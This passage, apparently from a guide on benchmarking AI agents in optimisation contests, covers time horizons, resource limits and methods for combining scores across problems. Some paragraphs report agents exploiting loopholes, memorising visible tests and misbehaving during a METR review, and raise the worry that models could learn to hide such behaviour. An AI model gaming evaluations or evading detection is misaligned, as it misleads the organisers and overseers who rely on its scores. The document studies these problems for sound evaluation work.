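|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The same runs give different time horizons depending on how exploits are scored, where the horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If exploits count as failures, the success rate falls from 70 per cent on four-hour tasks to 40 per cent on 16-hour tasks, and the horizon is about 10 hours. If exploited tasks are excluded, the agent succeeds on 4 out of 7 tasks at 16 hours and 2 out of 5 at 64 hours, which puts the horizon at about 29 hours. If exploits count as successes, the agent succeeds on 70 per cent of even the longest tasks, so the horizon is beyond 64 hours and can't be estimated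 more precisely from these data.

Counting exploits as failures is the safest rule for a contest, because it gives an agent no credit for breaking the rules. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the exploited tasks avoids this problem but removes mainly long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. It also assumes that the agent would have done as well on the excluded tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it takes shortcuts when a task is hard. Fixing the loophole and running the agents again, as Zhang and colleagues did, is better but more expensive.

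Whether researchers allow new algorithms can change which model wins. In *Omokage*, which allowed them, Gemini 4 Neon had the best average speed, at 198 per cent of the limit, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On the 24 kernels where no model changed the algorithm, Opus 5.5 led with 161 per cent to Neon's 136.

### What each defence misses

Organisers can start by recomputing the objective instead of relying on anything the entrant reports. A validator that works out the café's arrival time from the distances will reject the 24 km round, and GTOC 12's validator recalculated every trajectory. But recomputing can't correct a badly set problem. In the flawed *Omokage* network, every shortest distance really was zero, so an independent calculation would have confirmed the answers. It would also have confirmed any game that Stardust won for Astra.

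Fresh instances catch programs that have memorised the visible tests, such as the false C compiler, but they must not share the old instances' weaknesses. Another random network from the same generator would have had the same weakness, and in HPCAgent-Bench some agents relied on an input generator they could see. Fresh instances don't help when a contest asks for a single answer to published data. They also don't catch borrowed programs, because a good solver works on new data whoever wrote it.

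Tolerances matter because an entrant trying to get the best score will use any leeway it finds. If the café's validator allowed deliveries to be five minutes late, the 24 km round would pass and every strong entrant would submit it. A tighter tolerance removes this advantage, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of exploit and can reject good work. In *Omokage*, 66 valid programs beat the limit by doing part of the calculation in a less precise number format while keeping the result accurate enough. A validator that required identical digits would probably have rejected most of them.

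Human reviewers can recognise borrowed work and judge whether a shortcut defeats the purpose of the contest, but they are slow, so organisers often check only the winning entries. That protects the prizes, but exploits further down the ranking can still distort an agent's average, and other entrants may copy them before anyone checks. Reviewers also need a reason to be suspicious. For Zhang and colleagues, that reason was the hardware limit, but most optimisation contests have no such limit, and a surprisingly good score may simply be a new record.

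A review that finds no misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it might be more worried if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

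## How do limits on time and computing power change the ranking?

An agent can win a 30-minute contest and lose an eight-hour one on the same problem with the same validator. The ranking therefore depends partly on which resource the organisers limit and how much of it they allow.

### What organisers can limit

No single limit puts entrants on an equal footing:

| Limit | What one entrant can still have more of |
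|---|---|
| Hours | Faster models, agents working in parallel, processors |
| Evaluation calls | Thinking between calls, tests on a home-made validator |
| Processor time | Tokens |
| Tokens | Hours, processor time, dearer tokens |
| Money | Whatever that entrant can buy cheaply |

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, lists three agents with almost the same pass rate but very different bills:

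| Agent | Tasks passed | Runtime | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 3.1 Pro in Kimi Code | 43.4% | 61 hours | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 43.4% | 177 hours | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 42.6% | 80 hours | 5.1 million |

Opus 5.5 took nearly three times as long as Kimi to pass the same number of tasks. Astra passed one task fewer. It was slower than Kimi but wrote far fewer tokens, so a tight time limit would probably hurt Astra more, while a tight token limit would hurt Kimi more. The effect of a spending limit would depend on token prices. If Astra's tokens each cost twice as much as Kimi's, Astra's output would cost more despite being shorter.

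### Development time and running time

When entrants submit a program, one time limit applies to the agent's work and another to how long the finished program may run on each instance. In an AtCoder contest, an agent may have four hours to work on a program that can run for two seconds per instance.

A longer running time lets a program find better answers, but it gives the agent fewer chances to improve the program because testing uses up development time. Suppose an agent has eight hours, the program may run for ten minutes per instance, and there are 12 practice instances. Running them one after another takes two hours, so the agent can test at most four versions. With enough processors to run all 12 at once, it can test up to 48. If the program had only ten seconds per instance, the agent could test up to 240 versions even on one processor.

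The agent can save time by testing with shorter runs, but then it may pick the wrong program. A program that improves quickly and then stalls will look better in a one-minute test than one that needs the full ten minutes.

Agents also write algorithms that are too slow for the limit on the program's running time. Suppose a program tries to shorten a route with 1,000 stops by swapping pairs of them. There are about 500,000 pairs. If the program adds up the whole route after every swap, one pass takes roughly 500 million steps, or five seconds on a machine that does 100 million steps a second, so it can't finish the first pass within a two-second limit. But a swap changes at most four links, so a program that recalculates only those needs about eight steps per swap and finishes the pass in 0.04 seconds.

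In a trajectory competition, the search program's running time counts towards the agent's own working time, so a slow program leaves the agent less time to write a better one.

### Two curves that cross

A *score-against-budget curve* shows the best score an agent has reached after using a given amount of time or another resource. The curve never falls, because a worse attempt doesn't replace the best score so far.

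*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, fits such curves with the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β controls how steep the rise is. In an invented example, two agents both have β = 1. Agent A starts faster (t_mid = 0.5 hours) but has a lower ceiling (S_max = 60) than Agent B (t_mid = 2 hours, S_max = 90).

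| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 | 18 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 30 |
| 2 hours | 48 | 45 |
| 4 hours | 53 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 56 | 72 |

The curves cross at two and a half hours, when both agents have 50 points. Agent A would score much higher than the other agent in a 30-minute contest and much lower in an eight-hour one.

The formula follows from the model of progress in *EdgeBench*. If *x* is the share of the ceiling already reached, then *x* grows, for each proportional increase in time, at a rate of β × x × (1 − x). The model includes the factor *x* because solved parts help with unsolved ones, and the factor 1 − *x* because less remains to be solved as *x* rises. Since the model measures increases in time as proportions, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.

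### What twelve hours did for five models

ByteDance ran five models three times on each of 134 tasks, with each run lasting 12 hours. Nineteen of the tasks were in combinatorial optimisation, and the others ranged from software engineering to formal mathematics. The table gives average scores out of 100 over all the tasks.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
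| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

The ranking never changes when scores are averaged over many tasks, though the curves could still cross in other cases. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 came closest to swapping places, as the gap between them shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9. GPT-5.4's service was less available in the second half of the experiment, which may partly explain the narrower gap.

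Even with equal time limits, the models had different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Claude Opus 4.8 mainly ran with a window of a million tokens, while the harnesses for the other models condensed their history at 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. In a separate test on 42 tasks, Opus scored 5.8 points lower with a smaller window after two hours and 4.4 points lower after 12. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in the table is never more than four points, so the larger window could account for the whole lead.

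The formula fits these averages almost perfectly, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within a point. A single run does not follow such a curve. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, too late to count under a three-hour limit. It followed a long stretch of small gains and came when the agent worked out that one component was holding the score back.

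*EdgeBench* took its two-hour scores from runs that lasted 12 hours. An agent that knows it has only two hours may plan differently, for example by choosing a simpler method, so separate runs are a better test of a short budget. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) used separate runs, giving GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per task. One version of the agent kept its experience from earlier tasks, and the other started afresh each time. The experienced version's advantage in the final score shrank as the time limit grew, probably because the other version had time to discover the same things. A benchmark with a 15-minute limit would therefore make memory look more valuable than one with a 60-minute limit.

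### People against the clock

The best-known result about time limits, from METR's RE-Bench (2024), is now out of date. In that study, agents did better than human experts at AI research tasks when both had two hours, but worse when both had longer. The agents quickly produced decent solutions, while the experts kept improving theirs.

Later benchmarks give agents much longer. The tasks in *EdgeBench* took human experts 57 hours on average. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 programming and research tasks, released in September 2026, with up to 20 hours for each. They include rewriting the version-control program git in another language and training a weather-forecasting model. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that on the first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of the tasks.

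The second version runs every model five times per task and ranks it by its mean score. It also publishes the best and worst of the five scores, along with the average cost and duration. Such tests are expensive because five runs of 34 tasks at 20 hours each take up to 3,400 hours per model, compared with 85 hours under a 30-minute limit. An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between longer runs and more runs.

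Some agents now beat experts' finished work within hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers deleted the central piece of code from 48 published computer science projects and gave agents five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code 28 times and GPT-6 Astra 22 times. But the original researchers had no five-hour limit, so these results don't update RE-Bench's comparison of people and agents given equal time. AtCoder's world final of July 2026 is closer to such a comparison. Human contestants had two days and OpenAI's system still won easily, although it may have worked through the night.

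### One long run or several short ones

An agent with eight hours can work on one attempt throughout, or make four separate two-hour attempts and submit the best. If *p* is the chance that a short attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Which plan is better depends on what happens to an attempt as it gets older:

| Problem | One 2-hour attempt | Best of four 2-hour attempts | One 8-hour attempt |
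|---|---|---|---|
| The first design decides almost everything | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| A good design takes hours to build | 2% | 8% | 60% |

The figures for single attempts are invented. In the first row, an attempt that hasn't succeeded after two hours is probably stuck with a bad design, so starting again is the best option. In the second row, almost no attempts succeed within two hours, and restarting loses the early work. If the chance of success in the next hour were the same at every stage, the two plans would be equally good.

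*EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run with six two-hour runs on 17 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The 12-hour run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. The agent was evidently building on what it had learned, because if only luck mattered, the best of six separate tries would have scored higher.

The best way to divide a fixed amount of computing time can depend on the model. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark about speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with the same total processor hours split three ways: one long run, two half-length runs or four quarter-length runs. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Claude did better with short runs on three of the six, including both of the smallest-scale ones. A contest that let entrants restart and keep their best result would therefore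 help Claude on half of these tasks and Astra on none.

The result here also depends on when the runs are compared. On one task, both models' long runs were behind the better of two shorter runs at 12 hours. Astra's long run overtook it after 13.9 hours and Claude's after 12.7, so a comparison at 12 hours would have made restarting look better. By then, the two short runs had also used twice as much processor time as the long run, since each had run for 12 hours.

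*Infrathon* has only six tasks and one full-length run per model on each, so it can't show why the two models differ. One plausible explanation, from *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write control programs for robots, is that splitting a fixed budget helps only if the model reaches its first success quickly enough. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the best of three short attempts than with one long session, even though the attempt with the highest validation score was often the one that had overfitted the validation data. With three times the budget, three full-length sessions beat one for every model in the study.

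*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) analysed 52 runs in which a language model repeatedly revised a control program, and worked out afterwards the best way to divide a fixed number of revisions into runs. Runs of 10 to 20 revisions were close to the best possible plan, while single tries and runs of 30 did much worse.

### Two hours with one graphics processor

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives an agent two hours and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible. Its four scenarios test the delay before an answer begins, how fast it is written, the number of requests served at once, and a mixture of all three. The score is the speed relative to a simple baseline. A server that fails, loses accuracy or breaks the rules scores 1, the same as no improvement.

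The best of 15 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 8.08 times the baseline speed. The standard serving program vLLM reached 4.05 times the baseline with its default settings. SMAC reached 11.53 times in the same two hours as the agents. It is an ordinary search program that tries combinations of vLLM's settings, and it uses no language model and therefore no tokens. People had chosen which settings it would vary, but the agents could have found those settings in the documentation.

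More time would not have closed the gap, judging by a test with three older models. The table shows two of them.

| Model | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.42 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.81 |

The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose slowly from 1.05 after one hour to 1.35 after eight. The order stayed the same, as in *EdgeBench*. The small declines after two hours are well within the margin of error, but the lack of any gain is striking.

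*InferenceBench* scores the server that is running when time is up, so these figures can fall with more time, unlike a curve of best scores. Longer runs more often ended with a server that didn't work or broke the rules, and an agent with a working server and six hours left has many opportunities to damage it.

The researchers also rescored each run by the best valid server it had measured at any point:

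| Agent's model | Final server | Best server during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08 | 9.44 |
| GLM-5 | 6.20 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16 | 8.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 6.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89 | 7.77 |

By this measure, Opus 4.6 rises from eighth place to third, and GLM-5 drops from second to fifth. Part of every increase is luck, since the highest of several measurements tends to be too high. But luck can hardly explain why Opus 4.6's score doubled; it had found good servers and did not keep them. A contest that kept each entrant's best valid submission, as many do, would have ranked these agents differently under the same time limit.

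Using the two hours better made a bigger difference than adding hours. The researchers wrote new instructions that told the agent to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 2.25 to 8.61, and 11 of its 12 runs ended with a valid server, up from five. GPT-5.4, which was more reliable to begin with, improved only from 5.08 to 5.51.

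### Stopping early and carrying on too long

Some agents leave most of their budget unused. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 on machine-learning tasks and told them to use as much of a 12-hour limit as possible. On average they finished far sooner, and several attempts could fit into six hours. Individual attempts got better with a higher limit, but the best result from several attempts barely improved once the limit for each reached three hours.

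Restarting can help simply by using time that would otherwise be wasted. If an agent stops after two of its eight hours, for example, three more attempts can use the remaining six. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) attributes most of the gain from restarts to this unused time, and less to a lucky new start. If so, an agent that worked to the deadline would gain less from restarting.

Other agents use all their time but do little with it. The harness in *InferenceBench* sent agents back to work whenever they stopped, yet in the median run the agent tried only one non-default set of vLLM settings. In 81 per cent of server restarts, the agent kept the same settings, so it was usually recovering from a crash. Almost all the agents had mentioned other techniques worth trying. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent tried a compressed number format, had problems, and dropped it while changing another setting at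 the same time, so it never learned whether the format was the cause.

The same thing happened over a longer period in *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, where scores mostly levelled off after about nine hours. The agents then spent a growing share of their effort on retries, debugging and near-copies of earlier experiments. The researchers suspect that the agents were losing track of what they had already done as their records grew.

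In July 2026, Charles Azam tested whether making agents persist would help with early stopping. The test used an unpublished problem from KIRO 2018, a student contest, which asks for the cheapest fibre-optic network. Azam's own best network cost 34,123. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 30 minutes per run, with or without a persistence mode that sends an agent back to work if it stops before reaching its goal. Runs with the mode beat their matched runs without it more often than they lost, but their average cost was higher.

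The two findings are compatible, as four invented pairs of runs show:

| Pair | Normal mode | Persistence mode | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,900 | 34,600 | Persistence |
| 2 | 35,100 | 34,800 | Persistence |
| 3 | 34,700 | 34,500 | Persistence |
| 4 | 34,800 | 37,000 | Normal |
| Average | 34,875 | 35,225 | Normal |

Persistence does slightly better in three pairs and much worse in one. Azam made too few runs to establish that the real mode behaves like this, and a single bad run can shift such a small average. If it does behave this way, its value depends on the contest rules. Persistence would be worth having for an entrant who may submit the best of several runs, because they can ignore an occasional bad one, but an entrant with only one run might prefer to leave it off.

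## How can scores from different problems be put on one scale?

Azam could average the persistence runs because every network was scored in the same unit. Most benchmarks cover several problems, and kilograms of ore, metres of cable and seconds of running time can't be averaged together. Converting each score to a percentage of the perfect score would solve this, but the perfect score is usually unknown.

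The table shows the scores of three invented agents, Ash, Birch and Cedar, on three invented problems. Higher scores are better for ore, and lower scores are better for cable and time.

| | Ore mined | Cable laid | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 19,800 kg | 1,010 m | 40 s |
| Birch | 19,000 kg | 1,100 m | 24 s |
| Cedar | 12,000 kg | 1,400 m | 15 s |
| Reference solver | 16,000 kg | 1,250 m | 20 s |
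| Best known | 20,000 kg | 1,000 m | 10 s |

If the organiser adds the ore and subtracts the cable and the time, changing the units can reverse the ranking. In kilograms, metres and seconds, Ash wins with 18,750, followed by Birch with 17,876 and Cedar with 10,585. In tonnes, kilometres and seconds, Cedar wins with −4.4, followed by Birch with −6.1 and Ash with −21.2.

### Three methods, three winners

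The *gap to best known* gets rid of the units. If *f* is the agent's result and *b* the best anyone has reported, the gap in per cent is

100 × (f − b) / b

when lower is better, and 100 × (b − f) / b when higher is better. The organiser then averages the gaps.

Another method compares each result with that of a reference solver. The ratio is *f* / *f*_ref when higher is better and *f*_ref / *f* when lower is better, so anything above 1 beats the reference. The usual way to combine *n* such ratios is the geometric mean,

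(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

An agent that is twice as good as the reference on one problem and half as good on another gets a geometric mean of √(2 × 0.5) = 1. An ordinary average would give it 1.25, as if it were better than the reference overall.

The *average rank* uses only the order of the agents on each problem. Ash comes first on ore, first on cable and third on time, so its average rank is 1.67.

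| | Mean gap to best known | Geometric mean of ratios | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 100.7% | 0.91 | **1.67** |
| Birch | 51.7% | **1.04** | 2.00 |
| Cedar | **43.3%** | 0.96 | 2.33 |

Each method produces a different winner. Ash has almost equalled two records, but its running time is 300 per cent above the best known, which outweighs its other results in the mean gap. The formula helps Cedar, whose ore result is poor, because the gap for ore cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the gap for running time has no limit. Birch is never best at anything but has no very bad results.

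Mean gap and average rank can also conflict on real results. Lv and colleagues report each problem separately, but their gaps for programs written from scratch can be averaged across flow-shop scheduling, the travelling salesman problem and truck loading. Kimi K3 then has a smaller mean gap than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 7.4 per cent against 11.3 per cent. But DeepSeek did better on two of the three problems, and it has the better average rank among the three agents, 1.33 against Kimi's 2.00.

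### Where these scales go wrong

A percentage gap depends on what the objective includes. Suppose any layout needs at least 900 m of cable. Birch's 1,100 m is 10 per cent above the best known value of 1,000 m. If the organiser counts only the cable beyond 900 m, Birch has 200 m against 100 m, a gap of 100 per cent. If the best known value is zero, as it might be for minutes of delay, the percentage gap is undefined.

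*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning machine-learning models, uses a scale with two fixed points:

(result − baseline) / (anchor − baseline)

On this scale, a result equal to the baseline scores 0, and one equal to the anchor scores 1. With the reference solver as the baseline and the best known layout as the anchor, Birch scores (1,250 − 1,100) / (1,250 − 1,000) = 0.6 for cable, whether or not the unavoidable 900 m is included. But if the baseline and anchor are close together, small differences in results produce very large differences in score. *AgentHPOBench* therefore limits each score to between −1 and 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the anchor.

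*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, scores the best model on each task as 1 and the worst as 0. On this scale, Cedar scores 0 for cable. If a fourth agent enters and uses 5,000 m, Cedar's score rises to 0.90 even though its layout hasn't changed. GTOC 12's bonus also made scores depend on rivals, but its organisers intended that. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) avoids the problem by never using the results of the agents being compared to set its scale.

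Average ranks also depend on which agents enter. Suppose two new agents take the last two places on ore and cable but finish the third problem in 30 and 35 seconds. Ash drops to fifth on that problem, and its average rank worsens to 2.33. Birch stays at 2.00 and takes the lead, although neither new agent is a serious competitor.

Ranks also ignore the size of each win. In *Frontier-Eng*, GPT-5.4 had the best score, or tied for it, on 24 of the 47 tasks, but came last of the nine models on eight tasks. Its average rank was 3.54, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6's 3.63. The ranks don't show how far behind the other models GPT-5.4 was on the eight tasks where it came last.

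A mean gap has the opposite fault, since it doesn't show how often a program does very well. Lv and colleagues found that, on the larger travelling salesman instances, GLM-5.3's improved solver matched the best-known tour in eight of 210 runs, more than any other agent's solver, but came third of the four on mean gap.

### The cost of a rejected answer

Suppose the validator rejects Birch's ore plan. The effect on Birch's overall score depends heavily on the method:

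| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of ratios, rejection counts as 0 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean, rejection counts as 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean, rejection counts as 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Geometric mean, rejection counts as 0 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.33 |

With a geometric mean, one zero makes an agent's overall score zero, whatever its other results. *When Agents Fail* (2026) accepts this in an index that combines results across models. An organiser can replace the zero with a small number, but the table shows that the score then depends largely on which number they choose. With average rank, Birch loses only one place on one problem, because there are only three agents.

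Even in an ordinary average, a zero is hard to make up. An agent that scores 0.9 on each of ten problems would average 0.81 if one of those answers were rejected and scored zero. To get back to 0.9, it would have to score 1 on the other nine.

The gap to best known has no natural value for an invalid answer. Lv and colleagues give a full average only when every run is valid, and otherwise mark the result "not complete". They compare programs on the instances that every program solved in every run. This compares quality fairly on those instances, but it leaves out any instance that even one program failed, and the set can change whenever a program is added. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, also reports average quality on feasible answers, but its overall ranking divides each system's total by the same number. Otherwise an agent could raise its average by failing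 the hard tasks.

### How Frontier-Eng and HeuriGym combine feasibility with quality

*Frontier-Eng* counts only feasible attempts and ranks them by quality. Every agent starts with a feasible design, so its final score can't be lower than its starting score. This avoids zeros, but an agent that produces only infeasible designs gets the same score as one that produces feasible designs no better than the original. The benchmark also reports the share of tasks on which each model improved on the starting design. GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b did best by this measure, ahead of GPT-5.4.

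*HeuriGym* (2025) has nine problems, including airline crew planning and chip design, and measures the two things separately. *Yield* is the share of instances with a valid answer. *Quality* is the average, over those valid answers only, of

min(1, expert's cost / agent's cost)

An answer that costs twice as much as the expert's therefore has a quality of 0.5, and one that beats the expert still gets only 1. The *Quality-Yield Index* is the harmonic mean of the two:

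2 × Quality × Yield / (Quality + Yield)

If no answer is valid, Quality is undefined. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026), which uses the same measure, sets the index to zero in that case. In 2025 the best models reached about 0.6, where 1 is expert level.

The harmonic mean favours a balance between Quality and Yield. An agent that matches the expert on half the instances and fails on the rest has a Quality of 1 and a Yield of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.67. An agent with 0.7 for both scores 0.70. If the organiser had instead averaged over all instances and counted failures as zero, the first agent would have scored higher, with 0.50 against 0.49.

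Oddly, the index can also fall when an agent repairs an invalid answer. Suppose nine of an agent's ten answers are valid, and those nine average 0.5 in quality. Its index is 0.643. If it repairs the tenth answer, but the repaired answer costs ten times as much as the expert's, Yield rises to 1, Quality falls to 0.46 and the index drops to 0.630. If failures were instead counted as zero in the average, the repair would raise it from 0.45 to 0.46.

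### Using people as the scale

ALE-Bench uses AtCoder's *performance* value, which depends on where an agent would have placed among past contestants, so it doesn't need its own formula for quality. In some contests, the points that decide this place depend on other participants' results. For example, an agent's points on a test case may be the lowest objective value any participant achieved divided by the agent's own. Imajuku and colleagues recalculate everyone's points in these contests with the agent included.

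Performance values come from a method like the Elo ratings in chess. solved.ac's *Arena Rating System* describes another contest site's version, which in simplified form looks for the performance *X* that satisfies

sum over opponents of 1 / (1 + 10^((X − E) / 400)) = number of opponents who finished ahead

where *E* is an opponent's rating. Each term on the left is the chance that this opponent would beat a contestant of strength *X*. Suppose there are four opponents, all rated 1,200. A contestant who finishes third, behind two of them, gets 1,200, and one who finishes second gets about 1,391. Beating strong opponents is therefore worth more than beating weak ones, and a value from one contest can be compared with a value from another.

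The scale works less well at the top, because an agent that has beaten everyone can't rise any further. Small improvements also count unevenly, since a slightly better program can gain a hundred places where many people have similar scores but none where scores are far apart. An agent that scores zero on one problem falls to the bottom of that leaderboard, which lowers its average but doesn't change its other results.

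AtCoder also combines each contestant's performances into a *rating*, which its official account, atcoder_official, described as valuing "the best performance rather than the average performance". *AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) gives an unofficial version of the old formula. Each performance *p* is turned into the values *p* − 724 × ln(*j*) for *j* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The values from all performances are then sorted, highest first, and averaged with weights that start at about 17 per cent and shrink by about 17 per cent at each step.

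Under this formula, a contestant with five performances of 1,500 gets a rating of about 1,240. One with a 2,400 and four 900s gets about 1,450, despite averaging only 1,200. The formula encourages people to take risks and enter contests they might do badly in, but it overrates agents with uneven results, such as o4-mini-high. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI by average performance instead. According to AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System*, older results have counted for less since 2025, and short contests that year had half the weight of long ones.

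Medals turn the position on a human leaderboard into a pass or fail. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, use Kaggle's own thresholds:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

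In a contest with 1,000 teams, the first 12 places win gold and 100th place wins bronze, but 101st wins nothing. The benchmark's headline figure is the share of attempts that win any medal. In 2024, o1-preview with the AIDE harness won a medal in 16.9 per cent of attempts, and more than half of these medals were gold. Another 65.9 per cent produced a valid submission but won nothing, and 17.2 per cent produced no valid submission. The headline figure doesn't distinguish gold medals from bronze, or valid submissions that won nothing from attempts with no valid submission.

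### Performance profiles

People who compare conventional solvers often draw a curve instead of calculating a single number. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed the method in 2002. For each problem, they divide a solver's running time by the fastest time of any solver. The *performance profile* is then

ρ(τ) = share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ

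The value at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and the value at τ = 2 is the share it solved in at most twice the best time. For large τ, the curve levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve at all. A failure never counts as solved, so evaluators don't need to invent a penalty or discard the problem. Dolan and Moré point out that discarding problems that any solver failed on would disadvantage the most robust solvers. With n problems, a single problem can change the curve's height by at most 1/n.

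The curve can show why two users might choose different solvers. In one set of tests, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61 per cent of problems, while SNOPT was fastest on fewer but eventually solved over 90 per cent.

*A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016) demonstrates a defect in the method using three solvers on five problems, where lower scores are better.

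| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Solver A is within a factor of two of the best time on all five problems, C on three and B on two, so C appears to be second best. But removing A changes the best time on most problems to B's or C's. B is then within a factor of two of the best on all five problems, while C is still within that range on only three. A user who can't get A and picks the runner-up from the original curves would choose C, which is four times slower than B on the last two problems.

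This also happened in a real study of 207 problems. Solver mi35 had the lowest curve of three, but when Gould and Scott removed the leader, mi35's curve rose above that of the other remaining solver. They suggest repeatedly removing the best solver and redrawing the profiles. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) averages those successive curves into one, but the result still depends on which solvers took part.

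Opinions on performance profiles differ. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) counts them among the most widely used tools in continuous optimisation, while Mittelmann's *Decision Tree for Optimization Software* (2018) notes in capital letters that its solver benchmarks do not use them.

*Frontier-Eng* had to adapt the method because some of its scores are negative, which makes ratios meaningless. For each task, it subtracts the worst model's score from every score and adds 1. The ratios then depend on the units again. Scores of 0.5 and 0.9 become 1 and 1.4, so the weaker model is within a factor of 1.4 of the best. In thousandths, the same scores would be 500 and 900, which become 1 and 401, a factor of 401. GPT-5.4 was within a factor of 1.1 of the best on 33 of the 47 tasks, but so is every model on any task where all the scores lie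 within 0.1 of one another.

### The last per cent

None of these scales measures difficulty. Cutting the cable length from 1,400 m to 1,390 m may take one obvious correction, while cutting it from 1,010 m to 1,000 m may take a new algorithm, yet both reduce the gap by one percentage point.

The curve that *EdgeBench* fits to agents' progress gives an idea of how large the difference can be. With β = 1 and half the ceiling reached after one hour, progress looks like this:

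| Share of the ceiling | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 1 | 9 | 49 | 99 |

Going from 98 to 99 per cent takes 50 hours, longer than it takes to reach 98. Two agents scoring 98 and 99 per cent may therefore differ much more in ability than two scoring 50 and 60.

Putting the gap between an agent's score and the record on a logarithmic scale helps somewhat. This treats a reduction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent as equal to one from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the logarithm is undefined when an agent matches the record, because the gap is then zero, and a tenfold reduction may be harder on one problem than on another.

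### When a record falls

Suppose someone finds a cable layout of 950 m. Ash's gap on that problem rises from 1 per cent to 6.3 per cent and Birch's from 10 to 15.8 per cent, although neither agent's layout has changed. Someone who compares Ash's new figure with an older one could conclude that Ash has got worse.

A new record can even change the order of the agents. If the shortest known layout were 500 m, Birch's gap on cable would be 120 per cent and Cedar's 180 per cent. Their mean gaps over the three problems would be 88.3 and 90.0 per cent, so Birch would overtake Cedar, because each extra metre of cable would add more to the average gap. With the geometric mean of ratios, the order would stay the same, because a new reference value multiplies every agent's score by the same factor.

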